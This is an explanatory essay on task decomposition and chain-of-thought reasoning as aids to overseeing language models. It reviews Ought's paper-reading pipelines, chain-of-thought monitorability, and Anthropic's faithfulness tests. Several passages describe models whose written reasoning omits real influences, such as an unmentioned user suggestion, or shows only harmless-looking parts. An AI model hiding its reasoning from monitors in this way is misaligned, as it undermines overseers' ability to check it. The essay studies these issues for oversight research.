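Some classifications of alignment research distinguish factored cognition from process supervision by whether the subtasks are independent. They describe factored cognition as splitting a task into many mostly independent subtasks that solvers handle simultaneously, and process supervision as splitting it into a sequence of dependent subtasks, with a training signal at every stage.

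Whether subtasks depend on each other's answers is a reasonable way to distinguish two kinds of task, but using it to define factored cognition doesn't fit Ought's work. Under that definition, a worker who waits for one answer before asking the next question would no longer be doing factored cognition. Ought describes process-based systems as built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. A single system can therefore use factored cognition to produce the steps and process supervision to judge them.

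The same classification leads to the objection that factored cognition assumes tasks can run in parallel, while some are inherently sequential. Sorting is the usual example, because the number of steps that must be done in sequence grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of items, however many workers take part.

Sorting is nevertheless easy to split among people who know very little. To sort eight numbers, four workers first put one pair each in order. Two workers then each merge two sorted pairs into a list of four, and one worker merges the two lists of four. The rounds must happen in that order, but no worker needs more than two short sorted lists, and an overseer can check each merge by itself. The objection applies to how much time a developer can save by adding workers, but not to isolation, which gives an overseer small, self-contained pieces to check.

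### Answering questions about research papers

Ought later replaced the human workers with calls to a language model. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how they used this approach to answer questions about scientific papers while working on Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. Their model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, could handle only 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer combined, so a long paper didn't fit. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows unusually clearly what happens when a solver is given only part of a document.

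Iterated decomposition is a procedure for improving a split by trial and error:

1. Start with a minimal split, such as finding the most relevant passage and then answering from it.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Score the results.
4. For each wrong answer, look through the intermediate inputs and outputs to find the call that failed.
5. Improve that call, for instance by splitting it further, adding context or asking for step-by-step reasoning, and then repeat from step 2.

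The fourth step relies on checking each subtask separately. Ought built a tool called ICE (Interactive Composition Explorer) that recorded the input and output of every call and displayed them as a tree. When an answer was wrong, a developer could use the tree to see whether the program had picked the wrong passage or misread the right one.

The first of the three case studies asked whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The baseline was the method Elicit used at the time, which ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the model only the top one. It answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 71% of 48 trials and described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20. All 14 trials it misclassified had used a placebo, but the ranking missed the passage that stated this most clearly. In one oxytocin study, the top paragraph mentioned a "placebo-controlled" approach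 in passing, while the description of the placebo, a nasal spray with every ingredient except oxytocin, was elsewhere in the paper.

The researchers replaced this with two methods. The first asked the model about each paragraph separately, checking whether it indicated a placebo, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. These subtasks were independent in all three senses. The second asked in sequence what the groups in the trial were, what each received, whether any of them looked like a placebo group, and whether participants could tell which group they were in. Each of these calls depended on earlier ones. For the description, the program ranked the paragraphs again and gave the model several of the top-ranked paragraphs instead of just one.

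Classification rose to 98% and description from 25% to 65%. Almost all of the gain in classification came from the paragraph-by-paragraph questions. The sequence contributed little because its last step was unreliable, although the other steps worked. Whenever the sequence found a likely placebo group, the last step also found that participants might have been able to tell, so the answer was "unclear". A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on classification, so the yes-or-no question hardly needed a language model, but the same program described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

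The researchers also tried putting as much of the paper as would fit into one prompt and telling the model to think step by step. That scored 69% and 30%, close to the baseline. They also couldn't tell which part of the paper an answer came from, which made the answer hard to check.

The second case study asked which experiments a paper reported, which groups each experiment compared, and how well the participants in each group adhered to the treatment. The baseline was 53% accurate on adherence. In four-fifths of its errors, it said that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and in every such case the ranking had picked a paragraph without the answer. To improve the selection, the researchers had the model estimate how unlikely "not mentioned" was as the answer for each paragraph, and passed on all the paragraphs above a threshold. They then added an expert's worked examples to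 the prompt for the final answer. Together these changes raised accuracy to 70%.

For the third, the researchers tested whether the method they had developed for the second would transfer to another subject. They applied it to 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions that language-processing researchers had asked about papers in their field. The method did transfer, raising accuracy from 38% to 69%. Better selection accounted for 17 points of the improvement, and the worked examples for the other 14.

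### Giving the solver its context back

Even with better selection, the model still made errors because it lacked context. A selected paragraph might list the groups in a trial without identifying the trial or explaining its method, and the model then had trouble describing the groups correctly. This is the same problem as with *Pride and Prejudice*.

Reppert and colleagues tried to fix this problem while keeping the subtasks isolated. Before the model answered the question, a separate stage inserted missing context into each paragraph in square brackets, so that a solver could work from that paragraph without the rest of the paper. One example in the stage's prompt changes "It was headlined by Prince" to "It [The Super Bowl XLI halftime show] was headlined by Prince".

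With this stage, accuracy was 0.65 on experiments and 0.75 on groups, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 for the baseline. On adherence, it was 0.54, compared with 0.53. The researchers say this is because passages about adherence were mostly self-contained already, so the additions only introduced noise.

But the baseline also used the old method of selecting paragraphs, so these comparisons mix two changes. The paper reports results for the improved selection alone, which make it possible to separate them:

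| Method | Experiments | Groups | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Improved selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| Improved selection, context added | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| Improved selection, worked examples | 70% | 86% | 70% |

Adding context to the improved selection raised scores by ten points on experiments but lowered them by three on groups and seven on adherence. Experiments and groups had 50 test items each, so the gain was about five items and the loss on groups was one or two. The researchers spot-checked the bracketed additions but didn't measure their accuracy or relevance, so the experiment can't show whether added context is unhelpful in general or whether this model added the wrong things.

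Deciding what a solver needs is itself a task, and a model can do it badly. An isolated context should contain everything relevant and little else, but whoever prepares it has to understand the subtask well enough to know what is relevant. With too little context, the solver misreads the passage, and with too much, it has to find the answer among distractions, as happened here with adherence.

The headline improvements also don't measure the value of finer splitting, because much of the gain came from better selection and from examples that showed the model what sort of answer to give. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions mostly helped by letting the model use long documents more effectively, and a model that can read a whole paper at once may need less of that help.

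The conditions were also kinder than an overseer can usually expect. The overseers here were the developers, who always had the correct answer and used it to find faulty steps. When nobody knows the answer, an overseer can judge a step only by its own logic and its inputs. (Ought had earlier looked at a harder version of the problem, in which people judge single steps of an argument without seeing the rest.)

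### When written reasoning must have contributed

Reppert and colleagues explain another use of isolation in an appendix. A model can write out its reasoning before answering, but this doesn't let the overseer verify that the reasoning was causally necessary, because the question is still in the context and the model may have reached its answer by some other route.

When the work is split into two calls, the first receives the question and the source material and produces written reasoning. The second receives that reasoning and no other information that would let it solve the task directly. If the second call produces the right answer, and not by luck, the information must have come through the written reasoning. Reppert and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was part of the causal chain leading to the answer.

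The arithmetic example shows why the restriction on the second call matters. If the second call receives "17 × 24 + 38 × 12" along with the two intermediate results, it could ignore those results and redo the whole calculation. If it receives only "408 + 456", it has to use those numbers, so changing 408 to 508 should change the answer to 964. The argument therefore allows subtasks to depend on each other. Here the second call depends entirely on the first, and the argument works because the dependency passes through text that an overseer can read.

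We can conclude only that something in the text contributed, not which part. In one run of Ought's placebo program, a model call had to decide whether any group in a trial looked like a placebo group. It received the name and description of each group, but not the paper. One group was called "Placebo". The model may have used the description of an identical bottle without the drug, or it may have used only the name. Similarly, if the written reasoning ends by stating the answer, the second call can copy that line and ignore everything above it.

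The argument also doesn't show how the first call produced its text. The model could have settled on an answer first and then written reasoning that led to it. The second call would depend on that reasoning just as much as if it were an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

It can also be hard to ensure that the second call has no other source of information, because a model retains knowledge from its training. For example, Fu and colleagues' models could summarize *The Count of Monte Cristo* from memory. If the second call receives notes on that novel and a question about its plot, it may be able to answer without using the notes. A developer can test for this by running the second call without them. If it still gives the right answer, its success with the notes is not evidence that it used them.

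## How chain-of-thought prompting breaks up a task

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got language models to write a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary prompt would follow the question with "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans of three make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

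For most of their maths tests, the researchers put eight examples like this before each new question. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only the answers, the model answered 27. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9 as the answer. The model had no extra training between the two attempts, but the second time, the 3 was already in its context when it did the addition.

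*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also trigger a chain of thought, without worked examples.

The gains from chain-of-thought prompting were large for their time. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 17.9% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K when prompted with ordinary examples, and 56.9% when the examples included chains of thought. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with chains of thought, and the smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

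Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without needing examples or a special instruction, so the prompt matters much less. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training affects the chain differently in ordinary and reasoning models. An ordinary model's training favours output that looks helpful and harmless, including any steps a user prompts it to write. Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, and the chain changes according to how well it leads to rewarded answers.

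This also changes who decides how to split the task. Wei and colleagues' examples showed the model one way to split it, and the choice could matter a great deal. Two of the researchers tried and failed to write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly. A reasoning model doesn't need such examples. Its training favours whatever steps lead to rewarded answers, even if no person would have split the task that way.

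### Why writing the steps down helps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below and can combine information from any earlier position in the text. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence when it predicts a token. A longer prompt lets the model do more operations in parallel but doesn't add layers.

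Suppose a model has 80 layers and works out an intermediate result in layer 60. Only the 20 layers above can use that result, even at later positions in the text. But if the model writes the result down, the written result enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and all 80 layers can work on it. In a model with L layers, the longest series of layers leading to an answer is L without written steps and at most L(T + 1) with T tokens of written steps. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of dependent operations must pass through the chain of thought at some point.

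The limit applies only to operations that have to happen in order. In 17 × 24 + 38 × 12, a model can work on both products at once in the same layers, and only the sum has to come later. A capable model may do all of this in one pass, but it couldn't do a calculation of several thousand dependent steps that way unless there was a shortcut.

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this explanation. They had models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots give the model extra passes, but a row of identical dots can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps at all. Writing the chain after the answer didn't help much either, as we should expect if the benefit comes from having the steps in context. (Nobody had trained these models to make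 use of dots, so the experiment doesn't show that extra passes are useless in general.)

### The externalized reasoning property

The externalized reasoning property is Korbak and colleagues' version of this argument for current AI systems. They claim that for "sufficiently difficult tasks", "Transformers must use chain of thought as a form of working ...", and that, by default, "humans can understand this chain of thought."

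In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same argument, Korbak defines "sufficiently difficult" tasks as ones that an agent couldn't complete without a chain of thought. This definition makes the claim about necessity true almost automatically. The claim still has substance because the limit on layers implies that every transformer has some tasks of this kind, though we can't identify those tasks from the limit alone. Recalling an obscure fact, for example, may be hard for a person but take a model very few sequential steps. Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer tasks to qualify as models become capable of more complex reasoning without writing it down.

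Korbak and colleagues think the written reasoning of current models is readable because models first learn from large amounts of human writing and then tend to use language much as people do. In principle, a model could instead give ordinary words entirely different meanings, and they would serve just as well as memory. Korbak and colleagues warn that future models may lose this readability, for example if a new architecture lets them reason at length internally without putting the intermediate results into words.

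Even when the property holds, it guarantees only that some of the relevant reasoning appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues say the chain could contain only the harmless-looking part. The property also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is split into subtasks. A chain of thought may be like a person's rough notes, which can hold every number they need for a calculation without dividing it into pieces that anyone else could follow.

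### Learning from intermediate answers

Intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn as well as easier to carry out. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved this for tasks that split into simple subtasks, each depending on only a few earlier results.

The main example is a puzzle about strings of bits (0s and 1s). Only half of the positions in a string count, and the model has to say whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, without being told which positions they are.

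If only positions 1, 3, 4 and 7 of the string 10110100 count, the relevant digits are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the number of 1s is odd. Someone who used only three of those four positions would correctly say whether the number is odd or even only half the time over many random strings. A learner that sees only final answers therefore gets no sign that it is getting close.

The subtasks solve this problem. Positions 1 and 3 contain an even number of 1s, positions 4 and 7 contain an odd number, and even plus odd is odd. During training, Wies and colleagues put the correct answers to these subtasks between the string and the final answer, so the model could learn each pair separately and then learn to combine the results.

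Their general theorem is that there are yes-or-no problems, with inputs of size d, for which both of these statements hold:

- With the answers to the subtasks, a simple network can reach any error rate ε > 0, and the number of training updates it needs grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε.
- Without those answers, any learning method that runs in polynomial time has an error rate above 1/2 − ε, for any constant ε > 0, which is barely better than guessing.

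"Polynomially" means no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so doubling the input multiplies the work by a limited factor. The negative half of the result relies on standard but unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

One step of the proof is useful by itself, because it limits how much errors can add up. Let eₜ be the probability of a mistake at step t when the model has the correct results of all earlier steps. Then, for n steps including the final answer:

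P(final answer wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If each of twenty steps has a 1% chance of error, the final answer will be wrong at most 20% of the time, assuming the sequence of subtasks is right. But a model that writes its own chain can also choose the wrong steps. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a smaller version of PaLM was asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. It multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24, without converting the feet to inches.

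The theorem doesn't directly apply to chain-of-thought prompting. It covers a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, which the researchers tested only by experiment. The transformer easily learned the puzzle for 32-bit strings when it had the subtask answers, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. More importantly, the theorem is about training in which someone supplies the right answer to every subtask. Prompting involves no training, and reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't supply the intermediate ones. So the result supports the general idea that hard tasks become manageable when split into steps, but it doesn't explain why a prompt makes PaLM better at arithmetic.

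A split that helps a model learn may be useless to an overseer. Wies and colleagues show that, with enough intermediate answers, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. To prove this, they break the calculation into logic gates, each of which combines a few bits. An overseer could check every gate and still not know whether the whole calculation works, just as they could check every line of a program separately and not know whether the program works.

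### What the answer depends on

Let q be the question, x the chain of thought and a the answer. The model produces them in this order:

- x ~ p(x | q)
- a ~ p(a | q, x)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", and p(x | q) is the probability that the model writes x when its context contains q. The chain itself also comes in steps. If it consists of x₁, …, xₙ, then:

p(x | q) = p(x₁ | q) · p(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

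Each step depends on the question q and on everything the model has written so far. The answer a does too, so the model can take it directly from q. In the extreme case, p(a | q, x) is the same for every chain x the model might write, so the chain has no effect on the answer. We can't tell from the formula how often this happens. But if getting from q to a takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model can't reliably give the right answer without using something in x.

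In two solutions that Wei and colleagues collected from LaMDA, another Google model, the result is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps. In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the model has to find how many are still sunbathing. It worked out that each group has 12 penguins and then correctly answered 12, without writing out a subtraction. It may have done the subtraction internally, or it may have repeated the last number it wrote. In the other problem, a third of 60 workers quit, and the model wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40". The equation is false, but 40 is the right number of workers, so the model can't have got it by doing the subtraction as written.

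Ordinary decomposition has a similar weakness at the recombination step, where whoever combines the subanswers can also see the original question q. The main difference is that a model writing step xᵢ of a chain of thought sees q and every earlier step, while an isolated solver of subquestion qᵢ doesn't see q.

### The case for and against calling it decomposition

The argument for treating chain-of-thought prompting as decomposition is that it replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. Wei and colleagues say that this is the goal of their method and that making models easier to interpret is "just a side effect". Some of their examples are clearly decompositions, such as working out how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. The chain of thought counts 9 one-digit, 90 two-digit and 401 three-digit numbers, then calculates 9 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3 = 1,392. The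 three counts don't depend on each other, so three people could do them separately.

The pattern of gains also supports this view. Chains of thought raised LaMDA's score from 7.6% to 44.9% on multi-step arithmetic problems, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on problems that take a single operation. If the chains helped mainly by getting the model to write more carefully, we might expect a bigger gain on the single-operation problems, where there was still plenty of room to improve.

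The argument against counting chain-of-thought prompting as task decomposition is that one model does all the work in one context. Someone who solves a problem on a single sheet of paper works in steps, but we wouldn't normally say they had divided it into separate tasks. The model also usually writes down results without stating the subtasks, so the reader has to work out which question each result answers.

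Some chains hardly split the task. In another of Wei and colleagues' examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the question offers five places he might go. According to the chain, the answer must be a place with a lot of people, and race tracks, deserts, apartments and roadblocks don't have many, but populated areas do. That one sentence contains nearly all the reasoning, and the claim about race tracks is doubtful. The chain reads like a justification for an answer someone already had. On the set of questions this example comes from, chains of thought raised PaLM's score only from 78.1% to 79.9%.

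Both arguments are correct but incomplete. A chain of thought can lay out the parts of a task, as in the keystroke example, even though a single model does them all in one context. How much that matters depends on which kind of independence an overseer needs.

### The arithmetic example as one chain

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 + 38 × 12 = 864 in one chain, with a line for each product and a line for the sum. The lines are the same as when separate people did the work, but the model still has the original expression in its context while it writes the sum. If it had written 508 instead of 408 on the first line, it might add the products as written and get 964, as a worker who saw only those products would. Or it might recalculate from the expression and answer 864, so a right answer is weaker evidence to an overseer that the lines above it are right. A wrong answer is also harder to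 trace, because the model may have made the mistake in a calculation it never wrote down.

The dependencies are the same as before, but the model can't solve the products in parallel because it has to write them one after the other. CeSIA asks that independent subtasks be solvable in parallel.

An overseer can still check each line separately here, because each one contains both a question and its answer. Many chains are less explicit. If the model had written "that makes 408 for the first part", an overseer would have to go back to the original question to find out what that part was. The line about the workers who quit is even harder to check, because "60 - 1/3 = 40" is wrong as an equation, but 40 is the right answer to "How many workers are left?" The overseer can't decide whether to accept the step without knowing which subtask it was meant to solve.

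A chain of thought always fails the test of isolation, however well the model writes it. The task mostly determines how its steps depend on each other, and whether an overseer can check them separately depends on how the model writes them. If independence is a matter of degree, many chains can still be called decompositions, but that doesn't justify claiming the benefits of isolation for them. In particular, Reppert and colleagues' argument that written reasoning must have contributed to the answer doesn't apply.

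### Where different authors place it

CeSIA's *Process Oversight* classifies chain-of-thought prompting as a task decomposition technique. If task decomposition aims for independent subtasks but can achieve this to varying degrees, chain-of-thought prompting is among the techniques that achieve it least.

*Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how language models interact with people, tools and other models, divides the task differently. It counts two subtasks, generating the thought and generating the answer, which the model typically completes in a single run. This matches the formula, in which the model draws x and then a. Under this division, every chain of thought counts as a decomposition, even one that only restates the question.

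That division doesn't help an overseer much. Wang and colleagues give the example of "What is the biggest animal in Africa?", which they split into asking which animals live in Africa, which of those are large, and which of the large ones is the largest. In a chain of thought, all three questions would belong to the subtask of generating the thought. Judging that subtask is about as hard as judging the whole solution, so it doesn't meet Wu and colleagues' condition that a subtask be simpler than its parent task.

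Yang and colleagues classify methods by how their subproblems fit together. They call chain-of-thought prompting an implicit decomposition because the model writes a solution without first identifying the subproblems. They also call it sequential, by which they mean that later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. This is the most informative of the three accounts because it points to two practical difficulties. The overseer has to reconstruct the subproblems, and an early error can spread to later steps. But a later step doesn't always depend on an earlier one. In the arithmetic chain, for example, the model writes the second product after the first but doesn't need the first to calculate it.

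Their classification also leaves out what information each step receives. The sequential group includes a system in which one model describes an image in words and a text-only language model then answers a question about it. The language model never receives the image, so any information it has about that particular picture must come from the description, which an overseer can read. A chain of thought is in the same group, although the model that writes the answer still has access to the whole question.

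## Methods between a single chain of thought and fully separate subtasks

Several prompting methods from 2022 and 2023 fall between keeping everything in one context and isolating every subtask, because they hide part of the context from the model at each step. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares plain chain-of-thought prompting with two alternatives. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and their answers in a single context, while in factored decomposition it answers each subquestion in an isolated context. The table lists these with three related methods, starting with the ones that show the model the most context.

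| Method | What the model sees when it works out one step | What it sees when it gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Original question, all earlier steps | The same |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | Original question, all earlier subquestions and answers | The same |
| Least-to-most prompting | Current subquestion, earlier subquestions and answers | Original question, earlier subquestions and answers |
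| Successive prompting | Current subquestion, source passage | Original question, source passage, all subquestions and answers |
| Selection-inference | A few selected facts | A few selected facts |
| Factored decomposition | Current subquestion | Original question, all subquestions and answers |

The rows are ordered by the middle column. The last column doesn't follow the same order, because only selection-inference hides the original question from the model at the end.

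### Hiding part of the context

In least-to-most prompting, the model lists the subproblems and then solves them in order, ending with the original problem. Each call to the model contains the subproblems solved so far, their solutions, and the next subproblem. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* by having models join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model gets only "think, machine" in one call and returns "ke". In the next call it gets that result and the full list, so it only has to add "g".

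The worked examples in the prompt had two or three words. On lists of four words, least-to-most prompting scored 94.0% and chain-of-thought prompting 84.2%. On lists of twelve, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%, and giving the chain-of-thought prompt more examples raised its score only to 38.4%. Most of the errors under least-to-most prompting came from dropping or adding a letter when joining the results.

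On GSM8K, whose maths problems are harder to split than a list of words, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain-of-thought prompting 60.9%. Least-to-most prompting did better on problems that need at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%) and slightly worse on those that need two. Zhou and colleagues had the model split and solve each problem in a single call, so the whole problem stayed in its context. The gain on long problems must therefore have come from listing the subproblems first rather than from a smaller context. When people split the problems by hand, the model could solve nearly all the ones it had failed, so finding the split seems to have been the main difficulty.

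Successive prompting alternates between two kinds of model call. The first takes a passage, the original question and the subquestions answered so far, and returns the next subquestion. The second takes only the passage and that subquestion, and returns an answer. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?" The first subquestion asks for all the field goals in the first half, and the answer is 12, 42 and 33 yards. The second asks which of those numbers is the largest. The third is "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?", and nothing in the input to the call that answers it indicates that the original question was about the longest field goal.

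Because the calls are separate, a developer can replace the model with an ordinary program where that works better. Dua and colleagues used a calculator for sorting, counting and arithmetic. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often need such operations, successive prompting with the calculator scored 31.9 out of 100 and chain-of-thought prompting scored 27.6. Without the calculator, successive prompting scored 29.9, so the calculator accounted for nearly half of the advantage. Successive prompting also chose new worked examples to suit each subquestion, which a single chain of thought can't do, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model gained from not seeing the original question. The calculator also makes oversight easier, because an overseer who has checked the subquestion can trust the calculator's answer.

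*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) presents a method for logic problems that come with a list of facts. A selection call receives the question and the facts, and picks the few needed for one step. An inference call receives only those few and writes what follows from them. If the question is what Emily is afraid of, the selection might be that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the inference would be that Emily is afraid of mice. The program adds each inference to the list of facts and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times. The last inference is the answer.

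No inference call sees the question, so the final answer has to come from the selected facts. This is similar to Reppert and colleagues' argument about reasoning that must have contributed to an answer. Selection is the weak point because the selection call does see the question and could pick facts that lead to a particular answer. The model also often made up facts when Creswell and colleagues let it write its selections freely, so they had it score the existing facts instead and used the highest-scoring ones. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored almost twice as high on ten sets of logic problems as it did with chain-of-thought prompting. However, the method assumes that the list contains every fact the model needs.

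### Which band came first?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used questions such as "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" Under plain chain-of-thought prompting, a model might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then answer yes.

Under chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote "When was the band The Shins formed?" and answered 1996, then wrote the same question about Paramore and answered 2004. Given a follow-up prompt in the same context to choose the most likely answer, it picked "Yes". The facts are the same as in the plain chain, but each comes with the question it answers, so an overseer doesn't have to work out what the step was for.

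Factored decomposition uses more calls:

1. The model sees the question and the choices, and lists the subquestions it wants answered.
2. A program sends each subquestion to the model in a new context. The call that receives "When was the band Paramore formed?" doesn't see The Shins, the choices or the original question.
3. The program returns the answers to the first context, where the model updates its list of open subquestions. Here nothing is left to ask, so it writes a marker to show that it has finished.
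4. A new call sees the original question, the choices, and both subquestions with their answers. It picks "Yes".

The third step matters more when subquestions depend on one another. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the question is the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's all-time scoring record. The model starts with three subquestions: who holds the record, who is the wife of (answer 1), and what is the maiden name of (answer 2). Once the first answer is known, the second subquestion becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", which the solver can answer without knowing about the record.

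An isolated context can contain a chain of thought. In one worked example for the answering call, the question is how many prime numbers are smaller than 5, and the solution goes through the numbers one by one before giving the answer. In factored decomposition, the other calls receive the answer without this reasoning.

### How the methods compared

Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested one model, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that take several steps to answer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers things people often get wrong. All three methods used the same 14 questions as worked examples. The researchers had originally chosen these for factored decomposition, adding examples to fix failures they noticed.

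| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model answered 79.7% of questions correctly when its worked examples showed only the answers, so all three methods improved accuracy on average.

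The next two measures test whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning. To plant a mistake, the researchers had the model, in a separate context, alter one step of its finished reasoning. They then had it rewrite every later step to follow on from the altered one, and asked for the final answer again. They did this at three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning has gone wrong, the model may have been ignoring the reasoning. (It may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which the percentage doesn't distinguish.)

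The researchers measured sensitivity to cutting by removing the end of the reasoning and checking whether the model still gave its original answer. They repeated this for every possible cut, from no reasoning to the full text. The score is roughly the average percentage of answers that differed from the original. It would be close to zero if the model's answer were already determined before it wrote anything.

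For the last measure, the researchers added a sentence to each question saying that the user thought a particular answer was correct but was curious what the model thought. The suggested answer was always wrong. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning that the researchers read. If its accuracy still falls, something influenced the answer that an overseer couldn't have learned about from the reasoning.

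Plain chain-of-thought prompting was the most accurate method under normal conditions, but factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness. Factored decomposition also became the most accurate method when the suggested answers were present. Subtracting each method's drop in accuracy from its normal score leaves about 65% for chain of thought, 57% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 73% for factored decomposition.

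### What the averages hide

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe chain-of-thought decomposition as intermediate in faithfulness. They based this ranking on an average of the test results, put on a common scale, and they make no claim about which test matters most. On the individual tests, chain-of-thought decomposition did far better than plain chain of thought on planted mistakes, about the same when the reasoning was cut short, and worse when the user suggested an answer. In that last test, both methods lost more accuracy than the 16.6 points the model lost when it answered without any written reasoning.

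Writing subquestions in one context didn't protect the model from the suggestion, probably because the suggestion was still in the context when the model wrote and answered every subquestion. An overseer mainly worried about hidden influences would have been better off with an ordinary chain of thought.

The researchers also tried a subtler influence by making "A" the right choice in every worked example. On questions where "A" was wrong, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for chain of thought and 2.8 for chain-of-thought decomposition. It rose by 2.1 for factored decomposition, a rise they attributed to noise. The advantage of isolation in resisting influence therefore comes almost entirely from the tests with suggested answers.

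The user's suggestion still had some influence on factored decomposition, because two of its steps receive the original question with everything the user added to it. If a user says that The Shins formed after Paramore, the call that looks up Paramore doesn't receive this remark, but the call that chooses the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer do. The final call can therefore bypass the written reasoning, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes as a shortcut from prompt to answer.

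The planted mistakes suggest that the model often used this shortcut. Suppose a planted mistake changes the date for The Shins to 2006. The final answer should change to "No", but the model can still answer "Yes" if it learned in training which band is older. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that proportion holds for each method, the model kept its original answer in at least half of those cases under factored decomposition, and in about six out of seven under plain chain of thought.

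The prompts also differed. In factored decomposition, the final prompt includes a statement that the subanswers have been "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and an instruction to defer to them. In the other two methods, the model is asked only for the most likely answer given what came before. The instruction to defer may explain some of the gap between 33.6% and 28.7%, but a model that follows it won't correct a wrong subanswer.

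The average accuracy also masks a loss on one benchmark. Compared with worked examples that showed only answers, factored decomposition scored six points higher on HotpotQA and four points higher on StrategyQA, but more than two points lower on OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA's elementary science questions often depend on a single fact, so splitting them may have helped little.

### Subquestions that lose the point

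Some of the lost accuracy came from subquestions that nobody could answer out of context. The prompt instructed the model never to write "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that was. The call that answered the subquestions included a worked example in which someone asks for the dog's name and the right response is "Unknown". The model still wrote subquestions that lacked the necessary context, and when one came back unanswered, it sometimes asked the question again without adding the missing context.

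A subquestion can also be clear without helping to answer the original question. One TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires, and the right choice is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. Under factored decomposition, the model asked whether vampires exist "according to common folklore and mythology", and the answer was no. It then asked when they are active and whether the moon affects them, and the last subanswer was "During a new moon". That wasn't one of the choices, so the model picked dark places. Under chain-of-thought decomposition, it also established that vampires are fictional, then asked about mythology and picked "at night". Both times, the model's written reasoning contained the fact it needed, but the model didn't use it. A real benefit of explicit subquestions is that an overseer can see where the reasoning strayed from the original question.

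Losing context can even look like an improvement. In an additional test, users described their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or research on language processing. A model unaffected by those opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases under factored decomposition, 5.2% under chain-of-thought decomposition and 4.7% under plain chain of thought. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as evidence of greater faithfulness. The model's reasoning discussed the user's views, so their influence was visible. Under factored decomposition, the subquestions probably left out those views, so the model couldn't use them.

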